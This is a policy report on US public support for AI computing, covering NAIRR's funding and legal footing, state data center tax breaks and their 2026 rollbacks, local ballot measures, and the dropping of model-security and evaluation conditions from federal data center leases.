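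The CREATE AI Act would establish NAIRR in law by amending the 2020 act (U.S. Congress' *CREATE AI Act*). Committees in both chambers approved an earlier version in 2024, but it never got a floor vote. According to LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025), the House science committee approved the current version 29 to 0 on June 25, 2026, and its sponsors are 26 Democrats and nine Republicans. Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced a companion bill in April, the trade publication MeriTalk reported. In June, the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, *Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence (CREATE AI)* (2026), listed no further action on the Senate bill.

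The full House had not voted on its version by early September. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The other route is a much broader bill, whose June discussion draft includes a section on NAIRR (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). But that draft also covers regulation of the most advanced AI models, so passing the NAIRR section would depend on a far more contentious debate.

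NAIRR has no line of its own in the summary tables of NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) either. The request says that NSF will move the program "beyond the pilot stage," but its chapter on AI gives no dollar amount for doing so. The Biden administration had requested a modest $30 million for the pilot in fiscal 2025. For 2026 and 2027, the closest available figures are for the larger budgets that could fund the program.

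| NSF budget (millions of dollars) | 2025 plan | 2026 enacted | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF in total | 8,826 | 8,750 | 3,963 |
| AI, across all of NSF | 965 | Not yet set in April 2026 | 655 |
| Computing directorate, which hosts NAIRR | 933 | Not yet set in April 2026 | 346 |
| That directorate's shared computing and networks | 137 | Not yet set in April 2026 | 83 |

The rows overlap because much of the AI money is also part of the computing directorate's budget. The 2026 entries are blank because Congress gave NSF nearly $7.2 billion for research in a single account, and six months into the fiscal year NSF's tables still listed the split among its directorates as undecided.

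Courts give agencies wide freedom over lump-sum appropriations like the one that funds NAIRR. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Indian Health Service had ended a program for disabled children that it paid for from a lump-sum appropriation. The Supreme Court held that judges could not review the decision, because Congress had left the choice to the agency. It also held that wishes in committee reports don't bind an agency unless Congress writes them into the law. If NSF ended NAIRR, users who sued would probably lose on the same ground. A law ordering NSF to run the program would change that.

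### What is happening to NSF

In 2025 NSF terminated more than $1 billion in grants, mostly for projects to bring more women and underrepresented groups into science. Its termination letters alleged no wrongdoing and said the grants no longer served the agency's priorities, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Association of Physics Teachers v. National Science Foundation*. The case continues, but that September a judge refused to block the terminations, partly because the claims over past grants probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims.

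The proposed cuts are much larger than the terminations. The administration requested $3.9 billion for NSF for 2026, a cut of 56.9% according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. Congress appropriated more than twice that, but for 2027 the administration asked for almost the same amount as it had for 2026. Under the 2027 request, NSF expects to make about 2,100 new research grants, down from 5,800 in 2025, and to fund 7% of research proposals, down from 18%.

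The request would cut NSF's AI budget by 32% and the whole agency's by 55%, so AI's share would rise from about 11% to 17%. The Association of American Universities (AAU), which lobbies for large research universities, still objects that the request makes substantial cuts even in the fields that the administration calls its priorities.

Congress's refusal to pass such cuts only partly protects NSF, because the executive branch can hold back money Congress has provided. In July 2026, lawmakers questioned the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, about nearly $1 billion of held-up NSF grants, and he said he wasn't aware of the details (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). A less familiar method affected the account that pays for NSF's large construction projects, including a new supercomputing facility in Texas. Congress put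 $234 million in that account for 2025 but labeled it emergency money, which an agency can spend only if the president also designates it as emergency money. Trump did not do so, and NSF planned to spend $23.4 million from the account that year, a tenth of what Congress had provided.

### The operations center, the hubs and the Genesis Mission

NAIRR gained support while NSF, its host, was under this pressure. The pilot would have expired in January 2026, according to Kelley (2026), in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*. NSF invited bids for a permanent operations center in September 2025, and a year later it gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run the center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The two will build a single national website, coordinate the organizations that supply computing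 and data, train users, and take over functions from the pilot.

This is the lean version the AI Action Plan described. The award averages $7 million a year, about an eighth of what the task force expected a central organization to cost, and it pays for coordination and support. The computing will have to come from other NSF programs, other agencies and companies. The award is a cooperative agreement, a type of grant in which the agency stays closely involved. NSF usually pays these year by year as money becomes available, so the five-year figure is planned but not guaranteed.

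The larger new sum is for the State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, a $100 million program that NSF announced on August 4, 2026. Groups of state and local governments, universities, companies and charities will apply for funding to expand access to computing in their regions and train people to use it. The operations center is supposed to connect the hubs to NAIRR. The hubs may outlast the center, because a state that has put its own money into a machine has a reason to keep it running. New York kept the chip research complex in Albany running after the Commerce Department canceled the federal contract.

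The administration's own flagship is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order put the Energy Department in charge of linking the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models into one platform. The mission had no defined budget at first. In July 2026 Kratsios told Congress that the government would spend $5 billion on AI in science, using money from NSF, NASA and other agencies. NSF joined the mission the same day, according to its chief of staff, Brian Stone, who was running the agency in the absence of a director (Stone, in *Statement from NSF Chief of Staff Brian Stone*).

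NAIRR and the Genesis Mission overlap, but they choose their projects differently. With NAIRR, a researcher proposes a question and reviewers decide whether to grant computing access for it. The Genesis Mission began with a list of national challenges chosen by the government. NAIRR's operators already present the center as part of the mission. The center's deputy director, Ashley Atkins, told Bruch that it is aligned with Genesis because it gives the wider research community access to computing, data and training.

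### If support ended

NSF could end NAIRR without closing a single large computer. Each part of the program would fare differently.

| Part of NAIRR | Who controls it | What would probably happen |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud credits and access to commercial models | Companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI | Donations could stop at once, or when current allocations run out |
| Energy Department and other agencies' machines | Those agencies | The machines would keep running for the agencies' own users |
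| University supercomputers | Universities, under separate NSF awards | They would keep running until those awards ended |
| Website, training and user support | The operations center | These would close, perhaps after a short wind-down |
| Regional hubs | States, universities and companies | Some could continue with local money |

The companies are the quickest to leave. The program has given them publicity and made researchers familiar with their products, and those benefits would shrink if the government stopped promoting it. Some companies would probably keep offering credits through their own academic programs, which they ran before NAIRR existed. But each company would then choose the recipients, and a researcher whose work criticized a company's products might reasonably hesitate to ask it for help.

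Researchers who need ordinary supercomputer time would lose the least. An older NSF program, ACCESS, offers time on many of the same university machines, and NSF's computing office supports more than 25,000 researchers and students in all, according to Apon (2026), in *Resources and Funding Opportunites for Research and Education*. NAIRR's users could apply to ACCESS, but waits would be longer if the 2027 request became law, since it would also cut the budget for shared computing by 39%. The Texas facility would add capacity later. It is one of the few parts of NSF's computing that the request protects, with $81 million for construction.

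The heaviest losses would fall on people at colleges without a computing center, who rely on the program's training and support as much as on its chips. Teachers would have to redesign courses. Most allocations last a year or less, so the damage would spread over about a year as projects expired and could not renew. The loss would be easy to overlook because it would leave no empty buildings and cause no layoffs on the scale of a canceled factory.

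### Safe because it is small, or easy to lose

The optimistic case rests on NAIRR's record since 2025. The program survived the revocation of the order that created it, and NSF expanded its role while cutting much else. Sponsors from both parties back it, and its users work in every state. Ending it would save almost nothing, since its operations center costs $7 million a year, less than a tenth of 1% of NSF's 2026 budget. Universities mention the program by name when they lobby for NSF, as in AAU's *NSF Brief February 2026* (2026). If beneficiaries defend programs, as the theory holds, NAIRR should have a modest constituency, and the hubs should enlarge it by giving state governments a stake.

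Some of that evidence is weaker than it looks. The committee vote shows that nobody on the committee opposed the bill, but not that anyone would fight for NAIRR when money is short. The 2024 version also had support in both parties, and it died without a vote. The surviving program is also a small part of the original plan. No administration or Congress has come close to funding the $2.6 billion version, so the program has always been too small to be an attractive target for cuts.

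In the pessimistic case, NSF could wind down the program without a vote, and few outsiders would notice. It could let the operations center's award shrink at each yearly payment, reserve more of the donated capacity for Genesis projects, or keep the name and website while changing the rules on who may apply. NSF already changes its description of the program with each budget. In its 2026 request, it called the pilot a proof of concept for a "potential" full resource (NSF). In its 2027 request, it promised to go beyond the pilot, and it could reverse that in a later one.

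NAIRR might even gain computing power if the Genesis Mission absorbed it, because the Energy Department has far larger machines than NSF. Researchers in materials science or fusion, which the government already treats as priorities, would probably benefit. Researchers whose questions no agency has made a priority would lose out, including some of those working on AI interpretability, security and trust, which NAIRR names among its goals.

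A statute would help, though less than its supporters tend to suggest. The Commerce Department canceled the chip research center's contract even though the center had a statute, but the law left Commerce with duties that GAO could check. The CREATE AI Act would create similar duties for NAIRR, making it hard to end quietly and giving users a better argument in court, but Congress would still have to fund it every year.

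Outright cancellation in the next year or two looks unlikely, because it would anger universities and members of both parties and save almost no money. Gradual absorption is more likely, and the early signs would be in the program's rules. If applicants on the new website start having to show how their project serves a national priority, the program will have changed its purpose without Congress voting on it.

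## Data center tax breaks and the turn in public opinion

Most public support for private AI computing in the United States comes through tax breaks. States exempt the equipment from sales tax, localities lower property taxes, and some utilities also offer special rates. Virginia alone gave up about $1.9 billion of tax revenue in 2025 to attract private data centers, while NSF pays about $7 million a year to coordinate NAIRR. Opinion turned against data centers in 2026, and around a dozen states cut or paused their tax breaks. Most of them left existing centers' benefits unchanged, but Minnesota and Washington did not.

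### How Virginia's exemption works

Forty states subsidize data centers, according to CBPP's *States Began Scaling Back Expensive Subsidies for Data Centers* (2026), a survey from a think tank that favors repeal. The most common subsidy is an exemption from sales tax on servers and other equipment. At least 14 states don't disclose what their subsidies cost, but Virginia, the state with the most data centers, does.

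A company that wants Virginia's data center sales tax exemption signs a memorandum of understanding with the state, as the Virginia Department of Taxation explained to legislators. It must invest at least $150 million and create 50 jobs, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Virginia Senate Proposes to End Data Center Tax Exemption in January*. It can then buy servers tax-free, and it reports its investment and hiring to the state's economic development agency. If the combined state and local rate is 6%, a company that buys $1 billion of servers saves $60 million. Legislators don't have to vote on the exemption every year, as they would for a grant.

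The exemption has cost far more than officials expected. The original estimate, in 2009, was $2.2 million. When Virginia renewed the exemption in 2016, officials expected it to cost $56.6 million in 2021, according to The Commonwealth Institute, a Virginia policy group that wants to end it. SWVA Today's *Va. budget leaders look for $1.6 billion from data centers* puts the 2025 cost at $1.9 billion in state and local taxes. The $1.6 billion in the headline is probably the state's share. Fifty-six companies claimed the exemption in 2025, and Virginia's legislative auditors found that five companies received 82% of the benefit.

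Ohio made the same kind of mistake over a shorter period. In 2024 it forecast that its exemption would cost $136 million in fiscal 2025, but the cost was nearly $1.6 billion (Levy, 2026, *Ohio calls time on data-center tax break after cost balloons*). Companies with exemptions reported investing $27.2 billion in Ohio in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Ohio suspends data center tax breaks after losing $1.5 billion in revenue*. At the state's 5.75% sales tax rate, the tax on that amount would come to about $1.56 billion. The forecast was based on earlier years, before companies began buying AI servers on this scale. The exemption also cost localities that levy their own sales taxes $166.8 million in 2024, on top of the state's $555 million, according to Signal Ohio.

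Like Spain's solar tariff, both exemptions had no firm limit on volume.

### What the tax breaks buy

Virginia's operators reported 1,610 net new jobs in fiscal 2025, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026). Dividing $1.9 billion by that number gives about $1.2 million per job. The count probably leaves out construction crews and suppliers, who do much of the work, so the tax break may be a better deal than that figure suggests. A broader estimate in SWVA Today is that the industry supports about 74,000 jobs in the state.

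Construction unions have been among the industry's most useful allies. Dorsey Hager, who leads a council of building trades unions in central Ohio, told Levy he was upset when the governor paused the exemption, because his members spend much of their time on data center projects. In Washington State, the electricians' and plumbers' unions testified against a cut alongside the industry's trade group. Opponents of the cut said data centers supported thousands of construction jobs and hundreds of permanent ones, and paid for libraries and schools in rural counties with few other large employers.

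Taxing a data center's electricity can raise significant revenue for a small place. Leddy (2026), in *States diverge on data center tax incentives*, describes Kentucky, which created a tax exemption for data center equipment in 2024 and expanded it in 2025, but still taxes the electricity. Many of its counties add a 3% tax on energy sales for their schools. Kentucky tax lawyer Mark Sommer gave the example of a 650-megawatt center running at 90% of capacity. At an assumed $60 per megawatt-hour, its power would cost about $307 million a year and the school tax would raise about $9 million, which Sommer said would more than double the funding per student in one of the state's smallest districts.

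Residents mostly object to things that a sales tax doesn't affect. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists demand for water and electricity, the amount of land, pressure on the local grid, and noise from cooling systems and generators. CBPP adds air pollution from the fossil fuels that supply the power. Residents also worry about their bills, because households pay part of the cost if a utility builds power lines and plants for a data center and charges all its customers for them. In 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered regulators to make data centers pay for their own connections, which addresses that complaint much more directly than ending a tax exemption would.

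The tax debate is mainly about budgets, but the reported cost of an exemption overstates what a state could recover by repealing it, because some companies would buy their servers for another state if they had to pay the tax. Losing an exemption could raise the cost of a project by 7% or more, according to Collins (2026), in *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions*, which could decide the choice between two similar sites. But companies can use the threat of leaving only while other states keep their exemptions. States grant exemptions partly to match their neighbors, so the argument for them weakens as the neighbors repeal theirs.

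### The states that cut back

According to CBPP, legislators in at least 25 states introduced bills in 2026 to repeal or restrict data center tax breaks, and eight states passed one. The governors of Illinois, Massachusetts, Nebraska and Ohio also acted on their own. The table lists the main changes, including one from 2025.

| State | What changed | Centers already built | What protected them |
|---|---|---|---|
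| Minnesota | Ended the exemption for electricity in 2025, but extended the one for equipment | Lost the electricity exemption | Nothing |
| Washington | Ended the exemption for replacement servers | Must pay tax on replacements | Nothing, although they held exemption certificates |
| Maine | Ended incentives for centers that open on or after August 1, 2026 | Kept their benefits | A grandfather clause based on opening date |
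| Ohio | Governor paused new exemptions | Kept their benefits | The pause covers only new requests |
| Arizona | Three-year pause on applications | Apparently kept their benefits | The pause covers only new applications |
| Illinois | Governor paused new incentive agreements | Apparently kept their benefits | Signed agreements |
| Virginia | Kept the exemption and added a tax on power use | Kept the exemption, but face the new tax | The budget deal, and signed memoranda |

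Maine was the only state to repeal all its data center subsidies, though the repeal applied only to new centers. Because the cutoff depends on when a center opens, a company still building on August 1 lost the incentives even if it had relied on them when it started the project. A cutoff based on the start of construction would have protected that company.

Ohio legislators voted to end the exemption in the 2025 budget, but Governor Mike DeWine vetoed the provision, citing construction work and high-tech jobs. In May 2026 he told the state's tax credit authority to stop considering new requests while a legislative committee studied the industry. The authority could still decide one pending request, and Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta kept their exemptions, according to News 5 Cleveland's *DeWine halts new sales-tax breaks for data centers*. Most of the $1.6 billion presumably goes to companies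 that already have exemptions, so the pause will save little at first. Hager worried most about developers who were still finalizing plans or permits, because they had spent money without yet securing the benefit. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation's applicants and the chip companies without final awards were in the same position.

In Arizona, Governor Katie Hobbs asked legislators to eliminate the data center tax exemption and got a pause on applications until June 30, 2029, according to MultiState (2026), a firm that tracks state laws. *Data centers dominated 2026 session* (Priest, 2026) links the change to public pushback against proposed projects. Alabama shortened how long companies can use its subsidies, and Oregon paused its subsidies for a study.

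Other attempts to end the tax breaks failed or were scaled back. North Carolina's governor, Josh Stein, wanted to end all the incentives, but the July budget deal would only have trimmed them (Skibell, 2026, *North Carolina budget deal would trim but not eliminate data center tax*). CBPP later reported that legislators had rewritten a repeal bill to remove a property tax exemption for solar energy instead.

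#### Virginia's compromise

A fight over Virginia's data center tax exemption held up the state budget for months. The state Senate voted to end the exemption early, on January 1, and its finance leaders called the date "firm as concrete". Governor Abigail Spanberger opposed ending it early. The industry said it had built in Virginia because of the exemption, which the state had expanded in 2023 in return for large investments.

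Aton (2026) reports in *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers* that Virginia's two chambers agreed in June to keep the exemption and add a capped tax on the industry's power use. Taylor (2026), in *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*, describes it as the first statewide tax of its kind. The state got some money from existing centers without withdrawing anything it had promised them.

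A repeal would have tested how well the signed memoranda protected companies. Venable's *Data Center Tax Incentives Under Pressure as States Reassess Costs* (2026), a law firm's note written before the deal, warned that companies might have to revisit the terms of their memoranda, the timing of their purchases and the prices in their contracts with tenants. A company with a signed memorandum would have a better case than one that had relied only on a law, but its strength would depend on whether the memorandum promised the exemption for a fixed period.

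### When existing centers lost their benefits

Minnesota and Washington made retroactive cuts, though milder ones than Spain's, because neither state taxed purchases that companies had already made.

Minnesota ended its sales tax exemption for electricity that data centers buy after June 30, 2025, including centers that had already qualified. It also extended the exemption for equipment from 20 years to 35 (Minnesota Department of Revenue, *2025 Sales and Use Tax Legislative Bulletin*, 2025). The electricity change should raise about $140 million over four years (Route Fifty, *Minnesota lawmakers extend tax breaks for Big Tech data centers*, 2025). Andrew Mathews, a Republican state senator, called it "a major tax increase on data centers already operating" and thought the longer equipment exemption did not make up for it (*Mathews speaks out on new data center laws and missed opportunities*).

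The exchange makes sense if the aim is to raise money without driving companies away. An operator can't move its building or its grid connection, so it will keep buying power in Minnesota and paying the tax. But it can choose where to put its next servers, and the longer exemption gives it a reason to choose Minnesota. The law also requires the largest new centers to pay prevailing wages and meet green building standards. It includes a clawback in the strict sense, because a company that misses the building standards has to repay the state.

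A Washington State law of April 1, 2026, ended the tax exemption for replacement data center equipment, effective July 1 (Bloomberg Tax, *Washington Removes Tax Exemption for Data Center Equipment Replacement*, 2026). It also ended the exemption for rural centers that had qualified by refurbishing an existing facility, but kept it for a new center's original servers. Companies held exemption certificates that were supposed to last until 2048 in rural counties and 2038 in urban ones, according to the Washington House of Representatives' *House Bill Report ESSB 6231* (2026).

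Operators typically replace servers every three to five years, so most of the exemption's value was in the replacements. Suppose a company buys $1 billion of servers now and replaces them at the same price every four years, four times in all. At the state's 6.5% rate, the exemption saves it $65 million on each purchase. At a 5% discount rate, the five savings are worth about $228 million today, and 72% of that comes from the replacements. If the exemption ends before the first replacement, the company keeps only the first $65 million.

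The short life of chips gives a data center owner some bargaining power, but it also hurts the owner, because the state can remove most of a promised tax break by ending it only for future purchases.

Opponents told the House finance committee that the certificates were contracts and the bill would breach them. They also argued that the state could not take away rights the companies had acquired or reverse a position the companies had relied on. These arguments are hard to win because US courts generally presume that a law sets a policy the legislature can later change, unless the law clearly shows an intention to make a contract. The certificates' long expiry dates help the companies' case, but legislators can still argue that the dates limit how long the benefits can last and don't promise that they will last that long.

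The committee approved the bill by 8 votes to 6. Its chair, April Berg, had sponsored the 2022 law that extended the exemption to urban counties, but voted to undo much of it. She told a reporter that "I can't say I support" the bill, but that she understood the need for it given the state's budget. *Data center tax break close to getting zapped by WA Legislature* (Ford, 2026) puts the revenue at more than $140 million every two years. Washington can probably risk losing some servers to other states, since operators also come for its cheap hydroelectric power.

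### The ballot measures of November 3

Voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centers on November 3, 2026, by CNBC's count (Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026)). Fortune counted 45 (Political Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026)). In both counts, the only result in the industry's favor was in Harwood, North Dakota.

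Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures. Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua approved outright bans, while Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned centers that use more than 25 megawatts. Illinois voters sided against the industry on all seven measures there, though at least some were advisory. In the same election, Sherrod Brown won a US Senate seat in Ohio after calling the Republican incumbent "the face of data centers".

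Measures like these reach the ballot where opponents have already organized, so the results are weak evidence of opinion in places that didn't vote. A statewide poll is better evidence. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers, according to Trapnell. Ohio ranks fifth among the states in data center projects, so many of the respondents have seen the industry's benefits as well as its drawbacks. By late May, about 18 Ohio communities had already enacted or considered moratoriums or other restrictions. In July, New York's governor ordered a one-year halt to new centers that use 50 megawatts or more.

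A local ban doesn't repeal a state tax exemption, but a company that can't build can't use the exemption. Opposition to the tax break and opposition to a local project also draw on different people. Few taxpayers notice what the tax break costs them, but a resident near a proposed site expects noise, traffic and possibly higher bills, and has a strong reason to attend a council meeting. According to policy feedback theory, the people who gain from a program should be the organized side. With data centers, the neighbors have organized too, and they outnumber the permanent employees.

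#### Harwood

Harwood has about 940 residents and lies 10 miles from Fargo. Its measure would have required an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings backed by substantial evidence before the city could approve large projects, but it would not have banned any. Residents rejected it 325 to 105. The mayor, Blake Hankey, opposed the measure and also objected to reading the result as a simple referendum on data centers, according to Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*.

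The city council had already rezoned 320 acres of farmland in September 2025 so that Applied Digital, a Texas company, could build a multibillion-dollar data center. Residents had raised concerns about noise, water, air quality, electricity bills and the town's character. The 2026 measure would have applied only to later projects, so it would not have affected Applied Digital's site.

A developer at an earlier stage has much less protection. Suppose it holds an option to buy a similar site and has spent $5 million on engineering and a deposit for the grid connection when the town votes for a ban. It loses most of the $5 million, and the town loses the expected property tax. But the developer hasn't bought the servers yet, and it can order them for a site somewhere else. Equipment and software made up about two-thirds of what Virginia's operators reported investing in fiscal 2024. A ban that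 applied to a finished site would cost the owner far more, which is one reason measures that spare existing sites meet less resistance.

### The fights scheduled for 2027

Washington's governor, Bob Ferguson, has proposed ending the state's last data center tax exemption, which covers servers for new centers and the labor to install them. Robinson reports in *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks* that Ferguson expects this to raise more than $25 million a year. The plan, which legislators have to approve, would also make developers pay for the power they use.

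In Ohio, a Republican and a Democrat have sponsored a bill that would bar new data center tax exemptions from October 2027. Focal News' *Bipartisan Ohio Bill Aims to End Data Center Tax Break* (2026) says the bill is unlikely to pass in the last weeks of the session. George Lang, a Republican senator, said at the hearing that the state "doesn't need the money". He said the upfront fees from a data center in Butler County far exceeded the sales tax it would have paid over ten years.

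Texas's data center tax exemption costs the state more than $1 billion a year and will soon be the most expensive of its kind in the country (Cobler and Mahajan, 2026, *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break*). Governor Abbott has pledged to work with the legislature, which next meets in 2027, to repeal it. If legislators keep the exemption for existing centers, as Ohio did, the state will recover little of that money for several years. If they tax replacement servers, as Washington State did, the state will recover money sooner, but companies that built in Texas because of the exemption will have a reason to put their next servers elsewhere.

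## What happened to safety conditions attached to public support

States usually ask data center companies for investment and jobs in return for tax breaks. Governments have much less often attached safety conditions, which are requirements about the security, testing or safe use of AI that recipients must meet to get or keep public support. The most ambitious US attempt came in January 2025, when President Biden offered federal land for AI data centers to companies that would protect their models from theft and let the government evaluate them. President Trump revoked the order six months later, before the Energy Department had asked for any bids. The department still offered the land, and by late 2026 two very large projects were moving ahead.

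### What the January 2025 order required

Six days before he left office, Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). It required the Defense and Energy secretaries each to find at least three suitable sites, if possible. Companies would lease the sites for "frontier" data centers, meaning those that could develop a model about as advanced as the best of its time. The departments were to invite proposals by March 31, 2025, and choose winners by June 30.

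Two of the lease terms dealt directly with AI safety. One required companies to follow cyber, physical and supply chain security standards for everything at the site, including model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. Anyone who steals the weights has the whole model and can remove its safeguards. The US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that tests advanced models, would help choose the standards. The other required the data center's owner or operator to sign a memorandum of understanding with the institute, agreeing to help evaluate the national security risks and other significant risks of models developed, run or stored at the site.

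The evaluation duty was weak. It set no standard that a model had to meet and gave the institute no power to stop a release. It applied to the data center's owner or operator, so a developer that only rented space might not have signed anything. The secretaries also had room to leave out lease terms they disliked, because they had to include the terms only as far as their legal powers allowed and as they thought consistent with national defense, national security or the public interest.

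The order also told the Defense Department to write regulations within a year to protect computing hardware at its sites, with penalties for violations, and told the Energy Department to impose much the same rules. The order was revoked before the year was up. Regulations would have been harder to remove than the order, because an agency generally has to go through a public process to repeal one.

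### The order that replaced it

On July 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). It revoked Biden's order but kept and widened federal support. The Interior and Energy departments would offer sites to developers, and the Defense Department could lease land on military bases. Projects could qualify for loans, grants or tax incentives in several ways, including committing $500 million or adding more than 100 megawatts of demand. The new order does not require developers to protect model weights or cooperate with evaluations.

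The White House explained the revocation in its fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) by objecting to "pages of DEI and climate requirements". The climate part is accurate, since Biden's order required companies to match a data center's electricity use hour by hour with new clean power. But the objection doesn't apply to the order's model security and testing duties, which disappeared because they were in the same document as the clean power rules.

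Order 14141 lasted six months longer than Biden's broader AI order, which Trump revoked in January 2025, but its main deadlines passed without effect. The Energy Department issued its first solicitation for a site in September 2025, after Order 14141 was revoked, so none of its leases contained the evaluation duty. If companies had signed leases by the summer, the duty would have been a contract term, and revoking the order alone would not have removed it.

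### What the Energy Department asked for instead

The day after the revocation, the Department of Energy announced it would seek developers for sites in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, according to its slides for a National Academies meeting. The law firm Perkins Coie lists four solicitations between September 9 and October 31. *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), the department's solicitation for Oak Ridge, Tennessee, shows which of the duties imposed under Biden the department still wanted.

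| Duty in Biden's order | Oak Ridge solicitation |
|---|---|
| Follow government security standards, including for model weights | Propose a security plan, which the department refines after selection |
| Sign an agreement to cooperate on model evaluations | Absent from the eligibility rules, project plan and selection factors |
| Report investors and exclude those who pose a security risk | Majority US ownership, disclosure of foreign ties and continuing reviews |
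| Help the government use AI for national security, and sell it access to models | Support for the department's missions, with computing for its researchers optional |
| Plan to offer spare computing to start-ups and small firms | No such duty |
| Match electricity use with new clean power, and explore other clean sources | New power supply expected, with geothermal and nuclear encouraged |
| Use some US-made advanced chips, or plan to | Use of domestic suppliers may count in a bid's favor |
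| Pay all costs, including market rent | Kept, and the return to the government is a leading selection factor |
| Aim for full operation by the end of 2027 | Six to 18 months for development and one to two years for construction |

The rules on foreign ownership became stricter. Biden's order required companies to report their investors and let the secretaries restrict particular investors. At Oak Ridge, a bidder had to be a US organization under majority US control, disclose the foreign connections of every private company in the project, and report changes within 15 business days. The department could end the lease over a risk it considered serious and impossible to reduce, and the bidder could not appeal.

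The security rules became more flexible. Each bidder would propose its own plan for cyber, physical and supply chain risks, and the department would monitor that plan for the life of the lease. Depending on how strict the department was, this could protect model weights as well as anything in Biden's order, or very little. The security plan was one of 17 items in the project plan, which was one of the two least important factors in choosing a winner. The department gave the most weight to the government's return and the bidder's finances.

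A later government would still have one way to add a testing duty. The solicitation bars a leaseholder from subletting without written approval, which the department may refuse for "any justifiable reason". Officials could approve a new tenant only if it agreed to let the government evaluate its models. The current department doesn't appear to plan this. Sweetspot's *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure and Energy Generation on DOE Land*, a summary on a site that tracks government tenders, reports that the department told bidders it would not restrict future tenants unless they were foreign. It also gives a lease term of 20 to 30 years, so any condition the department leaves out now could stay out for at least five presidential terms.

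### The sites that went ahead

The department received proposals for data centers at Oak Ridge by the December 2025 deadline, but in August 2026 it was turning them down "for now", Pounds reports in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*. A spokesman said the department would focus on completing and signing leases at two former uranium plants, Paducah in Kentucky and Portsmouth in Ohio, but had not ruled out data centers at Oak Ridge.

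The Department of Energy chose the investment firm Brookfield to build and run a 1.8-gigawatt campus at Paducah and NextEra Energy to supply the power. The department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) gives a cost of more than $100 billion, all from private investors, and an expected completion date of 2031. Andy Barr, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, said he had personally lobbied the energy secretary for the project.

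Portsmouth was not among the four sites of July 2025, but it has the larger project, a 10-gigawatt campus that SB Energy, owned by Japan's SoftBank, plans to build. OpenAI joined in August 2026, and the partners expect construction to take six years (Shillcock, 2026, *OpenAI joins data center venture at former nuclear enrichment site*). *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia* (Kanchwala) describes a signed lease, under which Nvidia will back the financing of the first 5 gigawatts and be the only chip supplier for them. *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus* (Forster, 2026), from a local public broadcaster, describes a plan to lease.

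OpenAI's landlord is SB Energy, not the government. Under Biden's order, SB Energy would have had to sign the memorandum on evaluations, although it doesn't develop the models that OpenAI would run at the site. The duty would have worked only if SB Energy had written matching terms into its private lease with OpenAI.

Conditions attached to federal land may also not cover all of the Ohio campus. In October 2026 the developers applied for state environmental permits for a six-building data center plan and a large gas plant, and Salley (2026), in *Beyond the PORTS Fence*, reports that the project is spreading onto private land around the old uranium plant. A term in a federal lease would not normally cover buildings there. The project was still some way from completion when an assistant energy secretary promoted it in Cincinnati that month, as Steffen (2026) reports in *Federal officials tout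 $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio*. If both projects keep to their schedules, they will be half built when the next president takes office in January 2029.

Biden's order called for data centers that did not raise other customers' electricity costs, and that concern did reappear at Paducah. The department now cites the president's Ratepayer Protection Pledge and promises that the project's power supply will exceed the campus's needs. Residents' anger over electricity bills gives politicians of both parties a motive to keep this promise. Kentucky's utility regulator must also approve the project's power agreement, which gives the promise some legal backing.

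### California's law and its unfunded computing cluster

California put safety duties and public compute in the same law without making either depend on the other. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. It also provides for CalCompute, a cluster that would widen access to public computing for research and other work that benefits the public.

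The safety duties took effect on January 1, 2026. The CalCompute section takes effect only if the legislature appropriates money for it, and the law appropriated none. Even with that money, the law requires only that a group of experts and officials design the cluster and report to the legislature by January 1, 2027. Building it would need another, much larger appropriation.

SB 53 imposes safety duties on large developers that would never need CalCompute, so the duties are not conditions attached to public support. This separation protects the duties better, because companies still have to report incidents even if California never builds the cluster. If SB 53 had imposed the duties only on companies that used CalCompute, they would apply to nobody today.

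The cluster has long had wide appeal, and it was also part of SB 1047, a stricter safety bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Universities and start-ups could support a bill that promised them computing time even if they had no strong view on safety rules. But that promise cost the legislature nothing when it passed SB 53, and universities and start-ups that have received no computing time have little to defend.

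### Public computing for safety research

Governments can also support safety work directly by giving researchers money or computing time. This support doesn't need a company's agreement, but it faces the same budget risks as any other public program.

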